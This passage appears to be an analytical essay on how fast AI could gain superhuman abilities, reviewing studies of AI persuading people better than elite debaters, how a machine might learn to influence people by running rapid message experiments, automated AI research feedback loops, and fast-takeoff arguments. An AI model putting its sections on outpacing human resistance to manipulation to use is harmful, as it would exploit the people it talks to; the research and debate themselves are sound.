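History also contains few independent examples of the events that matter most. Sotala retells a case from Klein in which a professor predicted how Poland's economy would respond to the end of communism. He used only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, and did fairly well, but unemployment rose more slowly than he expected. The government had probably been less ruthless about closing unproductive plants than it had promised. A learner could add the government's caution to its model of Poland, but it would have to guess how far the lesson applied to other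 countries. A thousand forecasts about one country's reforms wouldn't help much, because a single political decision could make most of them wrong at once.

### How persuasive are current systems?

A machine that can't predict how someone's life will go may still be able to change their mind quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who are unusually good at persuasion. Paid online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

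The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing, and the best could win £1,000. Other persuaders were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Persuader | Number of people | Shift in attitude compared with the control group |
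|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI models | none | about 13 points |

The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write about as little and as slowly as the debaters, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters. They also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted a group's persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell which claims were false.

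This is good evidence that a machine can bring more material to a conversation than a person can, but weak evidence that it understands people better, because the models were about as good as very good humans when they worked at human speed.

The experiment also hints that there may not be much skill to learn in this setting. The coached debaters had two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Within each group, persuaders differed by well under two points. A superintelligence might discover something that all these persuaders missed, but short text chats between strangers may leave little room for skill.

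In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers tried to raise money for Save the Children. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it after chatting with the AI or a canvasser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but that ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

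Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated. Nobody has measured whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

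The participants had also agreed to take part and had little to lose. The experiments can't show how the same models would do with someone who suspects a trick, has a friend arguing the other side, or is deciding about their life savings. In a study cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Knowing that a machine wrote something may therefore offer little protection, though people who know this aren't necessarily on guard against it.

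### Can recordings replace conversation?

Sotala argues that a machine could learn much of its social skill without talking to anyone. Chess players improve mostly by studying grandmasters' games, guessing each move before looking at what the grandmaster played. A machine could do the same with online videos, forums and email archives, guessing each reply before seeing it, and could study many conversations at once. Sotala admits that a machine can't simulate people as it can simulate chess, so it needs outside data to check its guesses, but he thinks existing records could supply a lot of it. He concludes that the need for interaction wouldn't necessarily limit the speed of learning very much.

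Language models have since provided a test of this idea, because their training text includes many conversations. Llama had no special training on psychology experiments, yet it predicted people's choices almost as well as models that psychologists had designed to do so (56% against 57%). Its training text may have described some of those experiments, which would make the result less impressive. The models that were more persuasive than the debaters had also learned mostly from text. Sotala was probably right that recordings can teach a machine how human conversations ordinarily go.

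Recordings are a much less reliable guide to influence, for the same reason that records of a drug given only to the sickest patients can mislead. Suppose a salesperson gives keen customers a short pitch, and half of them buy. Doubtful customers get a long pitch, and 20% of them buy, though only 10% would have bought after a short one. The short pitch looks far better in the records, even though the long pitch doubled sales among the people who heard it. A learner could correct for this only if the records also showed which customers were doubtful, but salespeople often judge that from customers' faces.

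Some archives contain the results of experiments, which can show what caused people to respond. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* uses thousands of tests from the website Upworthy, which showed randomly chosen groups of readers different headlines for the same story. Because the groups were random, a difference in clicks reflects the headline and not the audience. Large online companies have many more such results that outsiders can't see. A system with access to these would start with a good idea of what gets people to click, but it would know less about what gets them to trust a stranger or betray an employer, since hardly anyone runs experiments on that.

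A machine would need to interact with people itself to learn influence well. This may not take long, because it can vary its messages at random and see the replies immediately. Recordings would give it good first guesses, which it could then correct in a few rounds of conversation.

### When people adapt

Unlike atoms and proteins, people also change in response to attempts to predict or influence them. In 1994, 44% of the people who saw one of the first web banner advertisements reportedly clicked on it. Today far fewer than 1% click on a typical banner. A machine that had learned from the 1994 figures would have been badly wrong a few years later, even though its data had been accurate.

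Someone who knows that a machine is predicting them can also defeat it deliberately. If they choose between two options by secretly tossing a coin, no predictor, however intelligent, can be right more than half the time on average. The drawback is that they take the worse option half the time. Poker players and generals may accept this to stay unpredictable, but shoppers usually won't, so most everyday behaviour should remain about as predictable as it is now.

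How much people's adaptation slows a machine down depends on who adapts faster. Suppose people take 60 days to see through a new sales trick, and the machine then needs five days to find another. It would be without a working trick for only five days out of every 65. But after repeated manipulation, people may distrust all unexpected messages, and then a new trick wouldn't help. They can also screen what they read with their own AI systems. Sotala similarly notes that a general AI would arrive in a world that already had narrower AI tools, some of which could detect and counter it.

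### A day or forty years

Suppose a charity wants to know which of two messages brings in more donations. If 5% of people donate after one message and 6% after the other, the charity needs to try each message on about 8,150 people, or 16,300 in total, to detect the difference reliably. If each conversation takes ten minutes, one canvasser talking to people eight hours a day would need about 340 working days. An AI system could hold all 16,300 conversations in a day if that many people were available. It could then write a better pair of messages and test them the next day.

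A government that wants to know which kind of upbringing raises people's income at 40 can run a trial with thousands of children at once, but it still has to wait for them to turn 40. In the table, each learner goes through ten rounds, and the human team spends a week thinking in each.

| Outcome to be measured | Length of one test | Human team | Thinking 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation straight after the conversation | 1 day | 80 days | 10 days |
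| Donation four and a half months later | about 137 days | 3.9 years | 3.8 years |
| Income at 40 | 40 years | about 400 years | 400 years |

A learner studying lasting generosity faces almost the same problem as one studying childhood. The first two rows can involve the same messages and the same people, yet faster thinking makes learning eight times faster in one and only about 5% faster in the other.

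A sensible learner would begin with finished trials, whose results a machine can read in a second, instead of running ten forty-year trials in a row. In the 1960s, for example, the Perry Preschool Project in Michigan divided 123 children from poor families between a preschool programme and a control group, mostly at random. At 40, about 60% of those who had attended the programme earned at least $20,000 a year, compared with about 40% of the others.

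But 123 children are too few to detect a modest effect, or to show which part of the programme helped. Studies that followed children without assigning them to a programme include far more people, but they have the salesperson's problem, because parents who read to their children differ from other parents in many other ways. Measuring income at 30 instead of 40 might save ten years. A new idea about raising children would still take decades to test, and by then the job market would have changed, so the result would describe what had worked for children born a generation earlier.

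## How quickly can AI research improve the learner itself?

A fast learner can speed up AI research far more than it can speed up a forty-year trial of upbringing, because most AI experiments run on computers. A researcher thinks of a new learning method, trains a network with it and measures whether the network does better. If an AI system helps to find a method that makes its successor a better learner, the successor can help to find the next method. The term "software intelligence explosion" refers to progress that accelerates because AI improves AI software, without more chips.

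Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think companies may well automate AI research before most other work. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They point out that AI research is mostly digital and often has a clear measure of success, and that AI companies have unmatched data on how they do it. An agent can change training code, run a small test and read the result without waiting for anyone.

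### Experiments that stay slow

The largest training runs can take three months or more. Small runs are much quicker, but their results don't always hold at a larger scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when trained with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains otherwise. A researcher who had tested it only on tiny networks might have dropped it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. The paper also works out an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until the developer has enough computing power to exploit it.

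Experiments also need chips, so a system that proposes a thousand good experiments a day is of limited use to a company with enough chips to run only ten. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for its models' final training runs, and the other 90% for experiments and for training that didn't directly feed into a public product.

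### Growth per pass and generation time

Many models of an intelligence explosion use the equation

rate of improvement = k × A^r

where A is the AI's capability and k and r are constants. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If r is even slightly above 1, capability becomes infinite by a definite date. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how much this depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real improvements come in steps, because a new system can't help with research until it exists. His model works as follows:

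1. A system with some capability starts work on its successor.
2. After a certain time, the generation time, the successor is ready, and capability has gone up by some amount.
3. The successor starts the next pass, which may take a different time and bring a different gain.

Capability can become infinite by a definite date only if infinitely many passes fit into the time before it, so the passes must shorten fast enough for their lengths to add up to a finite total. Passes of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2 years, but passes of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no finite total. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzle about a runner who must repeatedly cover half the remaining distance.

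The gains also have to add up without limit, but each gain needn't be larger than the last. If infinitely many passes fit into two years, adding the same small amount each time is enough. If every pass takes six months, only four fit into two years, and four finite gains can't add up to an infinite total. Growth can still be faster than exponential in that case, and Ord considers this the more likely form of explosive growth.

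Suppose the first pass takes 6 months and each later one is 10% shorter. The total time for infinitely many passes is

6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

Now suppose that no pass can take less than a month, perhaps because some training run always takes that long. The passes reach this floor after 17 of them, at about 50 months, and from then on there is one a month. If each pass raises capability by 20%, growth is then ordinary exponential growth, at 20% a month. The outcome depends heavily on where the floor is:

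| Shortest possible pass | When passes stop getting shorter | Growth per year after that |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 31 months | 2.1-fold |
| 1 month | 50 months | 8.9-fold |
| 1 week | 58 months | about 13,000-fold |
| No minimum | never | infinite by month 60 |

Growth starts at 1.4-fold a year, with two passes a year, so a three-month floor would allow only a modest acceleration. The one-week row probably overstates growth, because a week of training and testing would usually bring a smaller gain than six months would.

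Some loops in AI development are already very short. Ord gives the example of an agent redesigning its own harness, which can take seconds. But these loops cover only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly while the model itself stays the same. Designing better pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from text, takes months. Replacing today's most advanced chip-printing technology would take decades.

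Ord expects growth to speed up as AI takes over the research, then settle into a faster exponential when generation times can't get any shorter, and finally level off. He doesn't find this reassuring, because a steady tenfold speedup would produce a decade of progress every year even without an explosion in the mathematical sense.

### Can more thinking make up for scarce chips?

Thinking would be plentiful once AI systems could do research at an expert level. Chan and colleagues estimate that the chips OpenAI uses to run its models could do the work of between 2 million and 200 million researchers, if such systems needed no more computing power than today's. Genewein and colleagues doubt that so many artificial researchers would make almost no difference, but add that these researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data.

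In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. If research labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power and a company responds by using 2% more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Above 1, either input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. At 0, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels, so a company with chips for only 100 experiments makes no more progress with a million researchers than with the few needed to run those 100.

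Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this number for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how the computing power each company used per employee changed with wages and chip prices between 2014 and 2024, and analysed the data in two ways.

| What researchers work with | Estimated elasticity | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
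| Computing power of any kind | 2.58 | More thinking can make up for scarce chips |
| Experiments close to the size of the largest models | −0.10, or zero within the margin of error | More thinking soon achieves nothing without more chips |

The results differ because computing power got much cheaper while the largest models grew even faster. Companies could buy far more computing power for the price of a researcher, and they did, which makes the two look like substitutes. But an experiment at close to full size became more expensive relative to a researcher, and companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power, as they would if they couldn't do without such experiments.

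Whitfill and Wu think an explosion driven by software alone is possible if the elasticity is above 1 and the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion would require each discovery to make the next so much easier that human researchers alone could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rely on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. As they acknowledge, this means assuming that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, though that number is central to their second estimate. A more recent estimate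 implies that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for research as for training in 2024. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Greater efficiency may not solve the problem. A method that halves the cost of training does so for both experiments and full-size runs. If the company spends the saving on a bigger model, it can afford no more full-size experiments than before.

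A better learner might need fewer full-size runs. If it could reliably predict their results from runs a thousandth of the size, the same chips would provide a thousand times as many useful experiments. Researchers already extrapolate from small runs, and better extrapolation is one of the most valuable things a superintelligence could contribute. But a single improvement of this kind would speed up research only once. For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips, the predictions would have to keep getting better.

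### How much AI has sped up AI research

Most of the figures on AI's contribution come from the companies that build the systems, or from people judging their own productivity.

| Self-reported by | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code that AI wrote | From a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Chan and colleagues |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development work that AI did with only high-level supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | Chan and colleagues |
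| Anthropic | Lines of code added per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Anthropic staff | Own productivity with Claude | About 4 times as high | Cunningham and colleagues |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing power used to run coding models | Up 100-fold in six months | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Technical workers surveyed by METR | Own productivity with AI | 1.4 to 2 times as high | Cunningham and colleagues |

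Anthropic describes the 26% as work that Claude "leads" (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). None of these figures directly measures how fast AI is improving. Eight times as many lines of code could mean eight times as much progress, or a lot of code that people wouldn't have bothered to write by hand.

People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved much since then, but the mistake is a reason to be cautious about surveys.

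The best outside measurement came out in November 2026, after METR spent about eleven weeks studying Anthropic using unpublished test results, information on training and computing power, and interviews with staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that, on Anthropic's own index of test results, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that growth in computing power didn't explain the change and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though it considered that share very uncertain.

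In informal polls at the company, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. They may have been exaggerating, but both numbers could be right under Amdahl's law. If AI makes people 12 times faster at 52% of the work that determines the pace, and no faster at the rest, the overall speedup is 1.9. The remaining work could include waiting for training runs. METR also found that Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and that progress didn't yet depend on contributions AI made entirely on its own.

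METR gave reasons why the true speedup could be smaller. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may have improved more on these than it has in general. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't verify much of the analysis, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

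### Is the feedback strong enough?

A company can double its pace once and then continue steadily at the new speed. For progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough to produce a larger improvement next time. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product of three numbers:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

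They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The numbers they use are:

- The return to research is about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both roughly tripled each year.
- The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index.
- The effect of capability on research is the unknown. The product exceeds 1 only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by about 15%.

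Cunningham and colleagues test whether AI is close to this threshold by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI hardly helped Anthropic's staff at the time of the first model and made them four times as productive by the time of the second, as the staff survey suggests. Productivity therefore rose by about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, and they think even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

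The estimate is an average over the whole period, so it could hide a recent change. If AI contributed nothing over the first 8 points and the entire fourfold gain came over the last 8, the recent figure would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect is probably growing. The threshold is also uncertain. They cite another estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that rate and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below even the average.

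Chan and colleagues consider what would happen once AI did all the research. They rely on estimates of r, here roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. If better software provides proportionally more artificial researchers, progress accelerates when r is above 1. The central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9.

With values in that range, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings take 17 months, and by the end progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. But for two of the three areas, the plausible range of r extends below 1, where progress would gradually slow. The estimates also come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to research may have come from more chips.

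The calculation also leaves out the time needed to train each new system. The ninth doubling takes only about two weeks, while a large training run takes three months. One run could include several doublings' worth of improvements, but the new system couldn't help with the research until the run was over. Chan and colleagues mention that developers could avoid this wait by further training an existing model instead of starting again, but they say it is unclear how much this can improve the model.

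Progress could also stop accelerating because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose half the cost of training comes from inefficient low-level code, which AI is good at optimising, and half from something it can't improve. Even if AI eliminated the first half, training would still cost half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, which end when the easy improvements run out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the researchers. Greater efficiency means more research from the same chips, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. While people remain essential for some tasks, adding more copies of the AI would help less and less.

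Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace past 2028. They think the shortage matters less for AI research than for fields such as biology, because work on software offers plenty of quick, verifiable rewards.

### A learner that needs fewer examples

A more sample-efficient learning algorithm could ease the data shortage and shorten each pass through the data. Suppose a training run takes 90 days to go through a large collection of text once. An algorithm that learned as much from a tenth of the text, with the same computation per word, would finish in 9 days. This would lower the minimum time needed to produce each new generation of models, and the same chips could run ten times as many experiments in the same time.

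That holds only if the algorithm doesn't need more computation for each word. The methods of Kim and colleagues, for example, needed less text but used more computation. If a method needs a tenth of the text but ten times as much computation per word, the run still takes 90 days. Such a method would help mainly with skills for which examples are scarce.

It isn't clear that automated research would find such an algorithm soon. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI agents might be good at improving benchmark scores but less good at making the major breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. They also acknowledge that a system could discover a highly sample-efficient algorithm while pursuing a benchmark. Sample efficiency is easy to measure, since researchers can give each candidate the same small amount of data and compare the results. But the algorithm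 that does best at small scale may lose its advantage at large scale.

### How much better could the software get?

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a rough research note from Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that better software could make AI about 10^13 times more efficient. They reach this number in two steps.

They start by comparing how much computation AI and people use to learn. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning, and they assume that training GPT-6, which didn't exist at the time, would take about 10^29. If each operation is equally useful, people learn with 100,000 times less computation, a gap of 5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

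They then add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain, because people spend little of their lives on focused study and much of the material they learn from is poor. Evolution also had to build the brain within biological limits, and people can pool knowledge only through language. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13. If efficiency kept tripling every year, 13 orders of magnitude would take about 27 years, or less than 3 years at ten times that pace.

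These figures are about computation, so they don't mean that a machine could learn from 10^12 times fewer examples than a person. Dividing a person's 200 million tokens of language by 10^4 leaves 20,000 tokens, about the length of a long essay, and dividing by 10^12 leaves far less than one token. Nobody could learn a profession from either amount, so most of the larger gains would have to come from doing the same learning with less computation. That would lower the computing costs of research but not the number of experiments needed on cells or patients.

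Critics object that the part beyond human efficiency is mostly guesswork. A later Forethought paper allowed a factor of 3 to 30 for fundamental improvements to the brain's way of learning. One critic asked why the factor couldn't be 300 or 3 million, since the known laws of physics hardly restrict it, and worried that a formal model would make the guesses look like evidence. One author replied that the numbers came partly from asking knowledgeable people to guess, and that he had probably understated the uncertainty. He still thought a simple model with explicit guesses was useful, because readers could substitute their own.

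The critic is right about the upper end, and the lower end is no more certain. Ord points out that progress could stall well before the physical limits, for instance because neural networks are far from the best possible design, or because nobody has the data to train certain skills. The later paper equated one order of magnitude with about a year of progress at the recent pace, and put the total gain beyond human efficiency at 4 to 10 years of progress. Replacing the factor of 30 with 3 million would add five more years.

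## How soon would skills outside AI research follow?

Suppose AI research speeds up greatly and a company builds a system far better than any person at designing and training neural networks. That system wouldn't yet know how to run a drug trial, build a bridge or get a budget through a parliament. Many forecasters think it would learn these things very quickly. In the forecast *AI 2027*, AI becomes vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task within a year of fully automating coding. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, calls this almost the default story of AI progress and argues that it is wrong.

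The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects that an AI system improving itself inside a data centre would have little but test scores to aim at. It would seem to approach superintelligence while getting no better at most things outside the laboratory. His argument goes as follows:

1. Mastering a skill usually takes practice, for machines as well as people.
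2. For most skills, AI companies have no suitable data for a model to practise on.
3. Better sample efficiency can't make up for this, because in most cases the data don't exist.
4. Simulations and synthetic data (examples that an AI system makes up) can't make up for it either.
5. The data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy, which takes time and money.

### Is there anything to practise on?

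Reed cites the uneven abilities of current models as evidence that skills need practice. The models outscore graduates of a top law school on the bar exam but can't practise law. Companies also seem to improve them one piece at a time. At Mechanize, a firm that builds training tasks for AI models, an engineer spends about a week on a task meant to fix a single failure. This work would be unnecessary if general intelligence brought every skill with it.

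That was a fair argument in May 2026, but later systems have weakened it somewhat. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than people did in games it had never seen, and Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for.

On missing data, Reed distinguishes descriptions of a task from records of someone doing it. The internet has plenty of advice about the card game Dominion, and Claude writes well about the game but isn't very good at playing it. Programming is the main exception, because code on the internet is the work itself. Reed suggests imagining how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed, and thinks most other jobs are in that position today. He doubts, for instance, that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

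The drone example is convincing, but descriptions and transcripts can teach more than Reed acknowledges. The models that were more persuasive than elite debaters had learned mostly from text.

He is right that a learner that needs a thousand times less data than today's models still can't learn without any. But people who start a new job have no data about it either, and they collect it by doing the job. His claim about sample efficiency shows that a machine would have to gather experience, but not that this would take long.

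Reed gives two reasons why simulation can't replace that experience. The first is that a system can't tell whether it is improving at a task it has no way to check. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test, even though programming is one of the easier skills to check. The second reason, which he calls more speculative, is that customers and voters reveal what they want by what they choose, so nobody can know what they want before someone offers them the choice. He compares this to the board game Twilight Imperium, which takes about twelve hours to play. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but the plan is useless within five minutes of play.

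Good players of such games don't depend on a plan made weeks earlier. Sotala, writing about AI, argues that experts in most games can't work out a win from the first move but react better than novices as play goes on. Reed's experience is a good argument against a system that plans everything inside a data centre, but a weaker one against a system that starts acting in the world early and learns quickly from its mistakes.

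### Inventing a better learner first

Forethought published its reply to arguments of this kind four months after Reed's essay. Forethought agrees that AI will need real-world data to learn real-world jobs. It mainly argues that AI researchers would first invent a learner that needs no more data than a person does, and that companies could then gather enough data for it within months.

This is Forethought's answer to the objection that each job would require millions of recorded examples. Forethought sees four ways to build such a learner. Training from scratch could become more efficient, though Forethought isn't sure this alone would match human efficiency. Models could get much better at learning from the material in their context, perhaps by keeping notes in an internal code richer than words. They could generate their own practice material from a small amount of real data. Or a large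 automated search could find an approach unlike today's neural networks.

That answer works only if a learner developed on digital tasks would also work outside them. Reed doubts it would, because developers can't compare two learning methods properly without a varied set of real problems. Forethought proposes developing a method on programming and mathematics, then testing it on very different things, such as World of Warcraft, accounting software and old government computer systems. If it works on those, it will probably work in a real job too. Forethought adds that companies can test for this deliberately, whereas human learning evolved without such deliberate testing.

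The transformer supports Forethought's view here, since researchers developed it for text and it later worked for images, sound and robot control. This is good evidence that learning methods transfer to new fields, but much weaker evidence that efficient learning does, because the transformer still needed large amounts of data in each one.

Dwarkesh Patel and Forethought both describe the AI companies' plan as automating AI research first and leaving the problem of sample efficiency to the automated researchers. Patel leaves open whether systems that learn so inefficiently could solve that problem. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter suggests they might not, because judging well which experiments to run requires keeping up with a changing field, and this may itself take a sample-efficient learner. Forethought thinks people would keep doing the parts of research with little data for a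 while, and that AI could otherwise get by with constant checking and a great deal of thought.

Forethought discusses three more objections, all about the research phase.

**Training data can't keep growing.** AI has improved partly because companies trained it on more and more text, and the supply is limited. Forethought replies that better software means getting the same ability from less data, and that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. This reply assumes that past gains came from better algorithms. But Forethought itself finds it plausible that a large part came from better data, and Reed cites two researchers who think so.

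Forethought is more worried about a related problem, though it counts this as a shortage of computing power rather than data. If algorithms would have improved only half as fast without growing computing power, estimates of r would have to be halved. The central estimates that Chan and colleagues use would fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.6–0.95, and progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

**Nobody can demonstrate superhuman work.** Companies now pay experts to produce training examples. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Once AI surpasses the best experts, they can no longer give it better examples to copy. Forethought answers that it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it, and that a model can produce better examples by thinking for longer. It expects the lack of human examples to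 slow every step by a similar proportion. If two successive steps would have taken four months and one month, they might instead take 6 months and 1.5 months, so progress would still accelerate.

That conclusion holds only if the slowdown is about equal at each step. If the first step took 50% longer but the second took six times as long, both would take six months, and there would be no acceleration. Equal slowdowns seem reasonable for programming, where computers can check much of the work, but less likely for skills where checking an answer takes years.

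**New methods start with little written about them.** Today's models understand the transformer because people wrote millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. When AI invents a replacement, only a few AI-written papers will describe it, and a model that learns inefficiently won't learn much from them. Forethought calls this disadvantage the paradigm tax. AI could write the tutorials itself, but Forethought admits that such material often teaches models less well than human writing does. The tax would be lower if that material improved, and it would disappear once models could learn a method from a few papers, as human researchers do.

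Forethought would be surprised if the slowdowns it discusses made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. This estimate is a judgement, not a calculation, but the general argument is sound, because an obstacle that lengthens every step by the same proportion delays an explosion without preventing it.

### Collecting the experience

Suppose that the better learner exists. Forethought's proposal for teaching it a job is to have 1,000 people who do that job record their screens and wear cameras for four months. That gives

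1,000 × 4 months = 4,000 months, or about 330 years of experience

Reed considers something similar, in which an AI company hires workers and records them, or even builds its own factories. He thinks the company would still have to deal with the real economy, and that this would be slow and expensive. So both sides expect the data to come from real workplaces, but they disagree about how long that would take.

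The 330 years would be much less useful for some jobs than for others, because they contain nothing that takes longer than four months. A learner repairing washing machines would complete hundreds of thousands of jobs, each with a clear result. If the job were running clinical trials, the learner would see a thousand fragments of trials, most of which wouldn't include both a decision and its outcome. Older records could fill some of the gaps, but they rarely include the reasons for people's decisions.

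Companies might also refuse to share what they know. Forethought considers this the bigger uncertainty, since many businesses depend on knowledge that their competitors lack. It gives the example of three firms that supply the bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches and earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third firm takes $4 of that because it controls the one thing that is still scarce. If all three sold and shared the profits equally, each would get $3, so any of them would do better by being the only one to hold out, but the deal collapses if two of them do.

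Forethought's preferred solution is for an AI company to train a model on one firm's data and let only that firm use it. The firm keeps its advantage, but the model learns more slowly than it would from many firms together. Employees may also resist training their replacements. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would still learn to do most work within a year of an intelligence explosion, because a firm that refused would soon lose to one that didn't. The commenter on its newsletter agreed that learning algorithms transfer well, but possibly gave more weight to the time needed to gather data and fit AI into existing organisations. Forethought's argument about competition doesn't apply to hospitals, courts or ministries, which rarely go out of business.

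The economic model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) assumes that people are more productive at tasks with little data and AI is more productive at tasks with a lot. The paper adds that a capable AI system may need data about its particular setting as well as a powerful general model. If that remains true, the order in which AI takes over jobs will depend on where data accumulate, not on how difficult the jobs seem to people. The model's assumption would not hold for a learner as efficient as Forethought expects.

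### Forecasts from days to decades

Sotala concludes in a 2016 preprint that AI systems could plausibly become "major or even dominant actors" within days or weeks. He looked for a minimum time that a system would need to reach superhuman ability and found only trivial limits, such as that it couldn't happen instantly. His conclusion is weaker than a forecast, because failing to find a minimum doesn't show that there isn't one. His argument is also limited to skills that a machine can learn from existing material, and he grants that physics would probably need new experiments.

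He was replying in part to *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016), which considers a fast takeoff unlikely. Hibbard builds on work by Matt Mahoney and argues that intelligence depends on both resources and knowledge. He expected the first human-level AI to need so much computing power that only a few institutions could afford it. Competition would already have made it fairly efficient, so neither its resources nor its efficiency could suddenly multiply. Its knowledge couldn't suddenly multiply either, because gaining knowledge requires interacting with the world.

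Hibbard was right about the cost, but his assumption about efficiency looks doubtful. Training methods have become roughly three times as efficient each year, and nothing suggests that they are close to a limit. His argument about knowledge, which is much the same as Reed's, has held up better. Even with slow growth, Hibbard thought the first systems would stay ahead by earning money and using it to become more intelligent, so he didn't expect many equally powerful systems.

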